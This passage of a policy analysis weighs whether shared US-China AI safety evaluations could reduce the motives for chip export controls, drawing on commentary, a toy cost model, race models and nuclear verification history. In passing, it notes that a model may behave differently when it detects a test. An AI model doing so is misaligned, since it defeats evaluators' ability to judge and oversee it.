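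Those sums are valid only if the nine measures were independent, and they weren't. Several belonged to the same trade dispute in 2025, and officials on both sides timed them around upcoming meetings. In September 2025, for example, Washington put 23 Chinese companies on the Entity List two days before trade talks in Madrid. When governments impose restrictions to gain leverage before a meeting, restrictions and meetings will occur close together whether or not the restrictions make the other side more cooperative.

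Chip controls and cooperation both increased partly because AI became more powerful. A stronger model gives Washington a reason to restrict chips and gives both governments a reason to talk about accidents. Chinese participation could therefore have grown despite the controls, and might have grown faster without them. Comparing dates also misses invitations that a Chinese developer quietly declined and offers of early access that it decided not to make.

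The comparison would be more informative if a Chinese institution joined a regular exercise, even one limited to Mandarin questions on downloadable models. Observers could then see whether it still sent the same staff and shared the same kinds of results after the next chip rule, and compare the work of listed and unlisted labs. They would also need a record of refusals by American lawyers and agencies, to avoid mistaking a missing licence for a Chinese boycott.

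## What participants say the controls do to cooperation

The people involved can offer explanations that a comparison of dates can't, such as why a Chinese laboratory turned down an invitation. But most of them want to change or defend the chip controls, and some can't speak freely.

### Whether export controls count as AI safety

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks Americans harm their own cause when they describe chip controls as a form of AI safety. According to a reply by siliconranch, her essay "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'" describes American researchers who told Chinese people about their work on export controls, or assumed those people supported it. She asks why anyone would expect a person from China to help with such research. She thinks this confusion offends the people Americans want to work with and makes China less willing to adopt safety practices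 that the West recommends. Chinese engineers who have heard chip controls called safety may well question the purpose of an invitation to a safety evaluation.

siliconranch, who works on export controls, agrees with Qian about the bad manners and traces them to a mistake in reasoning. The researchers start from the idea that an AI catastrophe would threaten everybody. They add that the danger grows as more actors obtain powerful AI, and that chip controls slow this spread. They conclude that everyone should support the controls. But the argument leaves out who keeps the chips. A Chinese researcher could agree that few people should control powerful AI and still object to all of them being American. siliconranch therefore tells Americans not to expect Chinese help.

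The reply still argues that controls are a safety measure because they limit the spread of dangerous systems. It compares the controls to nuclear policy, in which a country can try to stop others from getting weapons while working with them on reactor safety and waste. siliconranch prefers controls with cooperation to controls alone, and controls alone to cooperation alone.

The two writers disagree most about how much the controls hinder cooperation. siliconranch says engagement is only "slightly hindered", because groups such as Concordia AI and METR, an American evaluator of AI models, can talk to Chinese developers separately from the controls. siliconranch supports the controls, so the admission that they hinder engagement at all carries some weight.

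However, this separation is weakest in government testing. A Chinese developer could trust METR and still hesitate to show an unreleased model to CAISI, which is part of the department that administers the controls, or to Anthropic, which campaigns for them.

siliconranch also concedes that limiting China's frontier models hampers engagement unnecessarily, on the grounds that current models seemed well below the level of real danger. That premise is out of date now that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help. The reply suggests refusing to sell China any chips but giving Chinese companies broad access to rented ones, with monitoring for dangerous uses. In 2026 Washington moved in nearly the opposite direction, allowing some chip sales in January and restricting rented computing power in November.

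Both writers could be right, because a policy can reduce danger and still damage trust when its supporters call it a safety measure. Qian's claim about the label would gain support if Chinese researchers worked more readily with Americans who defended the controls as a competitive measure than with those who defended them as a safety measure. If they reacted equally badly to both groups, the problem would be the controls themselves, and renaming them would help little.

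### What Chinese officials and scholars object to

Xi Jinping made the official complaint in general terms at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. While calling for AI to stay under human control, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). He named no country, but Ng and Chan reported the remark as a criticism of American curbs on sharing technology (*China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, 2026).

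Commentary linked to the Chinese state has extended this complaint to the safety talks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke infers that Chinese officials have watched Washington use national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and fear it will use AI safety the same way.

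Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave them a new example in an essay that September, which called for slower AI development on safety grounds and cooperation with China but also wanted Washington to keep its restrictions on advanced chips. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded on 14 September by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, sees Beijing's main demand as an equal seat when countries set AI standards. That fits the remarks of Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, who told a security conference in Beijing the day after the ministry's statement that the two countries should build up their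 dialogue on AI.

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua's CISS, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that American institutions write most of the standards that testers use to judge American models, and that access to a model such as Mythos depends more on geopolitical camps than on anyone's safety record. As a result, Dong argues, terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" end up "giving export controls a respectable name". This is close to the reaction that Qian warns about.

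Dong is right that Chinese testers have little say in the standards or in who gets access. The point about geopolitical camps is weaker, because the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models also shut out citizens of allied countries.

Dong concludes that the two countries should design tests together without waiting for trust. Before a model's release, testers would check it for abilities such as writing attack code and deceiving people. After release, the system would record which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, and nobody could alter these records without leaving traces. Cryptography could let a developer prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. Dong accepts that these methods are immature and that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, so one certificate wouldn't be enough.

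Dong's colleague Xiao Qian is more concerned with who gets to use the technology. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao (2026) argues that Washington's concern has shifted from harm caused by AI to strategic competition, and that this makes cooperation harder but dialogue more urgent. Xiao also argues that security arguments may become "tools of exclusion". The main example is distillation, which Xiao calls a common technique that American companies have also used on one another. Xiao also credits tighter controls with speeding up China's own innovation.

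Other Chinese commentators want to keep the chip dispute separate from safety work. Sun Chenghao, also at CISS, separates competition over chips, models and export controls from shared risks such as cyberattacks and runaway agents, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) calls it unrealistic to expect either country to stop competing over chips, and proposes one list of "competitive red lines" and another of subjects for cooperation. The subjects for cooperation include recognising each other's standards for safety testing, which would save money for companies that sell in both markets.

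These views suggest that Chinese experts are still willing to cooperate to some extent despite the controls. But Dong, Xiao and Sun work at the same centre, which has run talks with Americans since 2019 and has an interest in continuing them. None of the three develops a frontier model or can offer access to one.

### How Chinese technology media read Amodei

Chinese technology writers were much kinder to Amodei in January 2026 than the foreign ministry was in September. His earlier essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", warns about the dangers of powerful AI and describes the Chinese Communist Party as a major threat. AI Era, a Chinese WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised it earnestly the day after it came out and called Amodei "gentle and elegant".

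Calvin Duff's study *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) examines 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western texts. The texts are Amodei's essay; "Situational Awareness", a case for keeping the United States ahead through a state-backed crash programme; "Superintelligence Strategy", on how states might deter one another; and "AI 2027", a story about a race between the United States and China. Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. Duff estimates that coverage of "AI 2027" and of Amodei's essay probably reached more than a million readers each.

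About 85% of the sources (roughly 52) reported the texts without taking a position. Duff sees this as serious and sympathetic engagement, and thinks people in official and unofficial talks can assume that technically informed Chinese participants already know the main Western arguments about losing control of AI. That would save time in meetings about what to test.

The coverage left out much of the politics, though. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the two countries, although all four texts discuss it at length. The share was 60% for coverage of "AI 2027" but only 18%, or about four articles, for Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay that omitted the paragraph singling out the Party. A recruitment company's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities". Duff thinks writers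 and editors probably made these changes themselves, since readers in China can open the originals and some articles did discuss the rivalry.

The friendly reception is therefore poor evidence that Chinese readers forgive support for chip controls, because many of them read a version of Amodei's writing with the politics removed. The sample also wasn't drawn from the engineers who would run a joint test. The reception is better evidence that Chinese readers take Western safety arguments seriously when those arguments are presented separately from arguments about containing China, and Qian wants the two kept separate.

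### Reasons that have little to do with chips

Some Chinese reluctance would probably remain even if Washington lifted every control. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) contrasts Silicon Valley's fear of an AI that nobody can stop with the simpler answer that officials in Beijing could cut the power, shut down the internet and arrest those responsible. Someone who trusts that answer has less reason to spend months testing whether a model resists shutdown.

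In Chinese policy, the word "control" can also refer to political control or to cybersecurity, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, by the American policy organisation SCSP (2026), describes a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that lists six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. Chen warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could cause unrest. SCSP argues that Chinese developers worry more about breaking domestic rules on political content than about distant catastrophes. The registration process for generative AI requires companies to document where their training data came from and file plans for handling forbidden output, according to the American legal-affairs site Lawfare. Opening these records to a foreign tester could get a company into trouble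 with the regulator, whatever the company thought of American chip policy.

A developer may also expect to benefit from other people's safety work without contributing much. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) collects the views of a dozen specialists, including Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics. He says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can "piggyback" on American alignment and security work. A company with that plan would have good reason to attend conferences and read papers, but little reason to give outsiders access to its models.

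The controls could still affect cooperation without causing resentment. Qian, whom Thompson also quotes, writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden leap in software. She links the Chinese view to the country's strength in manufacturing and its shortage of chips. If she is right, the controls may have helped persuade Chinese researchers that a sudden leap is unlikely, which would make testing for one seem less urgent.

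Neither Thompson, in his interviews, nor Duff, in his count, asked Chinese researchers whether they would join a safety evaluation or whether chip controls affected their answer, so we can't tell from their work how much any of these reasons matters. In a better study, researchers would ask staff at listed and unlisted laboratories whether they would join a specific exercise. They could tell half the staff, chosen at random, that the organiser supports chip controls. If a smaller share of that half agreed to join, that would be direct evidence for part of Qian's argument. The answers would have to be anonymous, and even then some people might not trust the promise of anonymity.

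### Complaints compared with conduct

Chinese officials have mostly complained and then taken part, most clearly in 2026. The table also includes Zhipu, the listed developer, whose behaviour is harder to interpret.

| Speaker | Objection | What the speaker or government did |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, July 2026 | Countries overstretch national security | Agreed in September to an AI dialogue and incident channel |
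| State-linked account, before the New York talks | Safety talks may become containment | Beijing sent Vice-Premier He Lifeng |
| Foreign ministry, 14 September 2026 | "Fearmongering" and confrontation | The New York talks took place six days later |
| Dong Ting, August 2026 | Evaluation serves American companies | Proposed jointly designed tests |
| Zhipu, January 2025 | Its Entity List entry | Kept publishing weights, but stayed out of Singapore's research agendas |

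This pattern suggests that the complaints are partly a way to bargain over the terms of cooperation. But the pattern mostly concerns officials, and the controls could have little effect on them while strongly affecting developers, whose decisions rarely become public.

Xi's objection also looks less like a principle because his government evidently accepts national security as a reason for its own restrictions on technology. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, citing risks to national security, as PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the proposal covers deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad but exempts access through a developer's online interface. Foreign testers could therefore query such a model but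 might not get their own copy.

Chinese researchers' statements need a different kind of caution. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a review of three prominent scientists' public comments, explains that experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines and sometimes repeat messages they have been told to promote. They have more freedom where leaders haven't settled on a view. Some may talk about safety partly to join an international class of far-sighted scientists. But most of the comments in the review were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, so they were unlikely to be mainly a performance for foreigners.

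One of the three scientists, Huang Tiejun, chairs BAAI, which the US added to its Entity List in March 2025. He signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In a mid-2025 interview, after the listing, he still wanted faster work on defences against AI risks but no longer emphasised slowing development. His comments don't show whether BAAI would share an unpublished test with Americans.

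Thorbecke reports Concordia AI's finding that Chinese researchers were publishing roughly 60% more frontier safety papers a month in April 2026 than in June 2025. Yet only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside any release in the past year. Interest in safety grew while most of the chip controls stayed in place, but a company can follow the research and still keep its own results private. According to SCSP, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. If those results were bad, the company would find it more comfortable to blame American hostility for turning outsiders away than to admit the problem.

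Americans also have reasons to slant their accounts. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies use the story of a race with China to promote policies ranging from export controls to lighter regulation. A company that says it is protecting the public from Chinese AI may also want to shield its market from competition. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials have called safety talks useful because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese participants who suspect that an evaluation would also be used to gather intelligence can cite these officials in support.

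In June 2025, when CnAISDA was new, the Carnegie Endowment gave three reasons why it might be difficult for it to work with the United States: uncertainty about CAISI's future, a US administration more interested in AI's opportunities than its dangers, and hawkish attitudes in both countries. Chip controls are one product of those attitudes, but a hawkish American official could refuse to work with Chinese testers even without the controls.

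## Would shared evaluation reduce the reasons for compute denial?

Without a joint American and Chinese test to learn from, the claim that shared venues ease the pressure to deny compute depends on an argument with three premises:

1. States deny a rival compute partly because they fear that its models are unsafe, or don't know how dangerous the models are.
2. Shared tests reduce that fear.
3. A state that is less afraid is under less pressure to deny compute.

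The strength of the argument depends on how much of the motive is fear, and on what the tests find.

Mark MacCarthy makes a similar argument in Tech Policy Press about access to models rather than chips. He expects Washington and Beijing to ban each other's models unless they get assurances about cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control. A neutral body would set standards on these dangers, and authorised auditors would test models and certify those that passed. Sites such as Hugging Face would host a foreign open model only if it had passed.

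The argument is weaker for chips. A certificate covers a finished model, which is what a country importing that model is worried about. But a company allowed to buy chips because one model tested well could use them for years to train models that nobody had tested.

### Four motives for withholding chips

One motive for denying compute is fear of accidents and misuse. Officials may worry that a Chinese model will escape control or help a terrorist, or that the race itself makes developers less careful. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes the view that an American lead leaves room for precautions, while each extra competitor makes careful testing harder. Good test results could reduce worry about a particular model, but they would not end the race.

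The military motive for the controls is more direct. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that supports them, wants to keep American technology away from the People's Liberation Army and slow China's training and use of frontier AI. A model's refusal to help criminals offers little reassurance, because an army with the weights can retrain the model to comply.

Washington also wants an economic lead. An essay in Lawfare argues that American policy is based on the mistaken assumption that the country can capture most of the income from AI by denying rivals its best models. Commercial interests can also favour exports, because chip companies want Chinese customers. According to Fudan University, Washington is torn between protecting its technological lead and keeping access to foreign markets.

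Finally, a government can trade controls for concessions. In July 2025 Treasury Secretary Bessent called the block on Nvidia's H20 "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). A month earlier he had told Congress that the resulting deal was not a quid pro quo.

| Motive | Effect of a good safety result | Effect of a bad safety result |
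|---|---|---|
| Accidents and misuse | Weakens the motive | Strengthens it, unless the developer repairs the fault |
| Military advantage | Little, because an army can remove safeguards | Strengthens it if the test also reveals high capability |
| Economic lead | May strengthen it, because a certified model is easier to sell | May weaken it by putting customers off |
| Bargaining power | None directly | None directly |

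Shared evaluation can therefore reliably reduce only one of the four motives, and only when the results are good. Recent decisions suggest that this motive has limited influence. When the US government eased the H20 and H200 controls, it asked for minerals and money but did not ask for safety tests.

### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows when testing would change a government's decision. All the numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a government expects to lose pA + R if its rival can buy chips freely. A is the harm an accident would do, p is the probability of an accident, and R is the loss from the rival's military or economic advantage. Denial removes half of this expected loss and costs 6 in lost sales, enforcement and retaliation. It is worthwhile if

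(pA + R) / 2 > 6.

Let A be 100, and suppose that shared testing cuts p from 0.10 to 0.04 because developers repair the faults that testers find.

| Loss from the rival's advantage | Benefit of denial before testing | Benefit after testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 5 | (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5 | (4 + 5) / 2 = 4.5 | Denial stops paying |
| R = 15 | (10 + 15) / 2 = 12.5 | (4 + 15) / 2 = 9.5 | Denial continues |
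| Testing raises R from 5 to 15 | (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5 | (4 + 15) / 2 = 9.5 | Denial pays more than before |

Denying compute is worthwhile when pA + R is more than 12. That requires R to be above 2 before testing and above 8 after it, so testing changes the decision only if R is between 2 and 8 and stays there. A government that is almost indifferent to its rival's power wouldn't have denied chips anyway, and one that greatly fears that power will keep denying them.

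Testing can reduce the pressure to deny compute without changing the decision. With R at 15, testing lowers the benefit of denial from 12.5 to 9.5, which is still greater than the cost. If China then raised the cost to 10, for example by banning mineral exports, the government would drop the controls. Without the tests, it would keep them. Shared evaluation might matter most when the government also has another reason to relax the controls.

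The example favors testing by assuming that it lowers p, but an accurate test can also raise it. Suppose the government thinks p is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.16, which averages 0.10, and the test reveals the true figure. With R at 5, the benefit of denial becomes either 4.5 or 10.5, so half the time the test strengthens the case for denial. Testing lowers p on average only if developers fix the problems testers find, or if the government's initial estimate was too high.

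The assumption that denial removes half the loss is also disputable. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight releases, points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. If the controls removed only a quarter of the loss, the benefit of denial at R = 5 would be 3.75, so denial wouldn't be worthwhile even before testing. At R = 15, testing would now change the decision by cutting the benefit from 6.25 to 4.75. The weaker the controls, the larger the rival's advantage has to be before a government would deny compute despite good test results.

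### When a test reveals a stronger rival

Testing could raise R because capability tests measure a model's strength as well as its danger. A model that can find flaws in a power company's network is a risk in the hands of criminals, and it is also evidence that its developer is catching up.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study the effect of such knowledge in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous technology, and each decides how much effort to spend on safety. Safety effort lowers the chance of a disaster but also lowers the state's performance, k. The chance that state 1 wins is

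1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is ahead by one unit wins about 73% of the time if m is 1 and more than 99% of the time if m is 5.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is safer overall when both sides' capabilities are public knowledge than when they are private, except when small leads are highly decisive. The two states compete less and take more care if they discover that they are far apart in capability, but they cut back sharply on safety to win if they discover that they are close.

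Officials could therefore draw different conclusions about chip controls from the same score. One who expects steady progress may be comfortable with the eight-month gap that CAISI measured for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, while one who thinks a few months could decide who wins may want tighter controls to widen it. The theoretical model doesn't include compute denial as an option, so it can't show which policy a government would choose. But a state willing to cut its own safety work to win would probably also be willing to slow its rival.

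Warnings about danger can have a similar effect. In Ding (2026), *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, a laboratory finds verifiable evidence that its own model is dangerous and decides whether to publish it. A public warning lets defenders repair their systems and makes it riskier for a competitor to rush. It also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, since advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. If this sign of progress is strong enough, the competitor sometimes speeds up, even though it believes the warning.

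In Ding's model, laboratories with the most valuable leads lose the most when a competitor speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often. Adding a confidential channel to the public one can greatly reduce how often a public warning prompts rivals to speed up. Ding finds that warnings reduce accident risk overall if the laboratory's only reason for reporting is to prevent a shared accident, but that outside rewards for reporting can undo this. The model is about companies, and nobody has tested it on governments. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that sharing more information always makes rivals less anxious.

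### Which safety work rivals can share

Testing can also raise R by teaching the rival something useful. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether cooperation on four kinds of technical safety work would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
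|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about a system | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols: written procedures and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure: shared software and computing | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations: methods for testing models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

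They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise against cooperating on the latter two.

Protocols score best because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. Two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on what a developer should do when a model crosses a threshold, without showing each other a model. The main danger is that governments and companies often use standards bodies to promote their own interests, which can lower the scientific quality of the resulting protocols.

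Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as how much compute a developer used or whether it trained a model on a particular dataset. The two sides can limit a check to facts they have agreed to reveal, but an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also learn how its security works. A partner could plant a flaw in the checking software and use it to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

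Evaluations are harder to share because the methods testers use to draw out a model's full ability can also help developers build more capable models. The instruction to "think step by step" began as a prompting trick, improved results on many tasks, and is now part of how some reasoning models work. Anyone trying to build a dangerous skill into a model could also use a test for that skill to measure their progress. The risks are much smaller for tests of false or biased content, and for general-purpose testing software such as Britain's Inspect.

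None of the researchers listed a Chinese institution as their affiliation, so the ratings probably describe Western worries better than Chinese ones. The ratings are also judgements, not measurements. The study doesn't estimate the benefits of cooperation, which matters here because the safest subjects to share are not the ones most likely to reassure a government. For example, an agreed procedure for biology tests wouldn't show a government what DeepSeek's next model can do.

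Verification could narrow that gap. A country could test its own model at home, then use a verifiable audit to prove to its rival that the reported result is accurate, without handing over the model. American and Soviet scientists worked on a comparable problem in 1988, when they jointly tested ways of measuring nuclear explosions. The methods for frontier models are still immature.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious about technical work, because many safety methods also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, and those people can reward Communist Party ideology as easily as honesty. Developers can use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired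 more efficient designs, which are especially useful to companies short of chips.

RAND also warns that safety improvements may encourage riskier use, as better "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage faster driving. If Chinese models became more reliable, China's army might put them into systems where a remaining fault could start a crisis. In the illustrative calculation, safety help that cuts p from 0.10 to 0.04 reduces the expected loss by 6. If that help also raises R by more than 6, denying compute becomes more attractive than it was without the help.

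RAND accepts that China's researchers would discover most of these methods anyway, but argues that a delay of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. This argument is stronger for private test sets than for published methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is now common knowledge, so discussing it reveals little, but a private collection of cyber tests that shows how to get the most out of a model could save a rival substantial work.

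RAND instead proposes talking about matters other than technology. Officials and experts could compare risk-management frameworks, define red lines, or exchange lessons on running a safety institute. They could also discuss incident reporting. The United States could learn from China here, since all three Chinese AI regulations that existed in early 2025 required some form of it. RAND thinks such contacts would help each side get to know people it may need later. The talks would transfer little technology, but they wouldn't help much in determining whether a particular model is safe.

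### Controls as a source of bargaining power

The opposing case is that chip controls make a safety agreement more likely, so relaxing them to encourage cooperation would be a mistake. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, makes this case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit.

McGuire argues that China is only about eight months behind, believes it can catch up, and sees safety talks as a way to get American technology. While that remains true, it won't accept limits on its own AI, and nobody could verify its compliance if it did. McGuire therefore wants Washington to close every gap in the controls and widen the lead to 18 or 24 months. If China felt far behind, McGuire argues, it would want limits on American AI badly enough to accept limits of its own, and it would comply for fear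 that better American models would be used to detect cheating.

McGuire also considers trying to change Beijing's mind by loosening the controls or by waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Loosening relies on China's goodwill, and waiting relies on a disaster severe enough to frighten everyone without ruining them. McGuire's plan would continue talks during the pressure campaign but limit them to safety.

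Bessent has made a milder version of the same point, telling CNBC that the two countries wouldn't be having these discussions if China were far ahead (quoted by Domino Theory). *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a formal study of risky technology races, also offers some theoretical support for keeping a lead. It finds that when competitors are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. The result is different when they are highly hostile, and it isn't obvious which case fits the United States and China.

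McGuire's plan gives Beijing little to gain by cooperating. If the talks exclude export controls, China can't get those controls eased by opening its models to testers, and pressure works as leverage only if the other side believes that complying will ease it. China could win restraint on American AI instead, but President Trump warned at the Shenzhen summit that regulation could hamper innovation.

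Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions whether chips give the US much leverage, given smuggling and more efficient algorithms. US policy also keeps changing. Trump scrapped Biden's worldwide licensing rule in May 2025 and relaxed the controls on some advanced chips, while Congress was working on a bill to track where chips end up. A Chinese negotiator would therefore have trouble knowing how far to rely on a promise to ease the controls.

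China may also want relief from chip controls less than it used to. The controls were absent from the May 2026 summit, which MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes partly to Beijing's progress towards self-sufficiency. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the 2022 controls "turbocharged" that effort. FDD replies that China began subsidising its chip industry in 2014. Both can be right, since the controls could have sped up a programme that was already under way.

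McGuire, however, estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. If that is even roughly correct, Chinese developers would still benefit greatly from better access to American chips, whatever their government says about self-reliance.

The more serious problem is that Washington has been using its leverage to get other things. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) calls the revenue-sharing deal for H200 chips a "pay-to-play scheme". Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) complained that such deals make security rules look negotiable. CSIS adds that American law limits export controls to genuine security and foreign-policy purposes, and that officials didn't historically bargain with them. Having already traded chip licences for minerals and money, Washington can't easily claim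 that trading them for safety tests would be improper, but each licence it grants for something else leaves it less to offer for tests.

### What a venue would need

A shared venue could affect compute denial only if officials believed its results and had some way to act on them. That requires credible access, protection for secrets, thresholds agreed in advance and a link between results and licences.

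Testers need access to the model at its strongest, with the safeguards off, and preferably before release. They also need to know that the company later released the same model. They can check this easily for a downloadable model by computing a digital fingerprint of the weights, which changes if anyone alters the file. A closed model could run on a secure computer that both sides had inspected, which would hide the test questions from the developer and the weights from the testers. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such arrangements can keep test data private. These arrangements wouldn't stop a model from behaving better because it detected that it was being tested.

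To protect secrets, the two sides have to agree on what they won't discuss. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wants testing to be the first subject of official talks, within limits. The two sides could compare ways of organising a red team, but they shouldn't reveal how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data or share the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into the models. Singer also wants the American government to consult its AI companies, which know best what a conversation might give away.

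Ding's model suggests keeping the most sensitive findings in a confidential channel. But confidential results won't reassure the legislators who vote on chip controls. A reasonable compromise would be to publish which thresholds an AI model crossed and whether the developer fixed the fault, while limiting the prompts and detailed scores to a small group.

Thresholds need to be set before anyone knows the results, or each government can decide afterwards that its rival's score was too high. Starting with methods has some Chinese support. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include people from CAICT, Alibaba and Huawei, proposes beginning with exchanges on method and joint evaluations. It also recommends that testers separate a model's harmful abilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, a distinction that matters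 most for open models.

The same document leaves out military uses, so a venue built on its proposals would do little about R. Governments also could not quickly accept each other's certificates. The conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for recognising foreign certificates, settling disputes and enforcing decisions across borders.

The link to licences is the hardest part to design. It would work better for rented computing power than for chips sold outright, because a supplier can cut off a renter who stops cooperating. Officials can already attach conditions to rentals through the November 2026 rule on remote access. For example, they could approve rentals for six months at a time if the customer had submitted its latest model for testing and repaired any serious fault within 30 days.

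Such a rule should reward taking part and fixing problems more than scoring well. If a developer could lose its computing power over one bad result, it would have a strong reason to hide a model's abilities or avoid evaluation. Large rewards also have drawbacks. In Ding's model, rewarding laboratories more for reporting dangers produces more warnings, but it also makes each warning more likely to lead a rival to speed up.

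Few people in Washington want to link chip policy to safety talks. Singer favours talks on testing but rejects any deal that trades chips for safety promises. MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of official talks, and McGuire wants the controls tightened whatever happens in the talks. Their caution makes sense, because a dispute over licences could easily take over a meeting about tests. But without a link, a shared venue can influence chip policy only by changing what officials believe, and the officials who worry most about China's power have the least reason to be reassured.

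The Commerce Department could try a weaker link without negotiating, by announcing which test results would count in a customer's favour when it reviews a licence application. Chinese developers could then decide whether to provide them. If none did, that would suggest they valued secrecy, or their own government's approval, more than American chips.

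## What earlier technical cooperation between rivals shows

Rival governments have cooperated on technical work while one of them was denying the other advanced technology. If shared testing eases that denial, this earlier cooperation should have led to looser controls. Three cases have a long enough record to check: a Soviet-American nuclear experiment in 1988, exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories in the 1990s, and American space cooperation with China, which Congress restricted in 2011.

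### Measuring each other's bombs

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were complying, but the US Senate didn't approve the treaty, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough to check.

The usual method was to record the explosion's seismic waves at distant stations. Analysts converted the strength of the waves, M, into the yield in kilotons, q, with the formula

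M = A + B log q + c,

where A and B came from earlier explosions of known size and c corrected for local geology. The correction caused most of the trouble. Hot rock under Nevada weakens the waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan doesn't, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same size. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give an example from 1965, when the Nevada formula turned an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska into one of 300 kilotons. In 1977 a US government panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990, American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

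The Reagan administration preferred to measure the size of explosions with a method called CORRTEX. A crew lowers an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The method brings foreigners into a secret site, and a one-metre error in the distance between the cable and the bomb can shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

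In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods on real explosions, according to the Reagan Library (1988). The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second in Kazakhstan four weeks later, and scientists from both countries attended each. Beforehand, each side gave the other rock samples and data on five past explosions, which helped both correct their seismic formulas.

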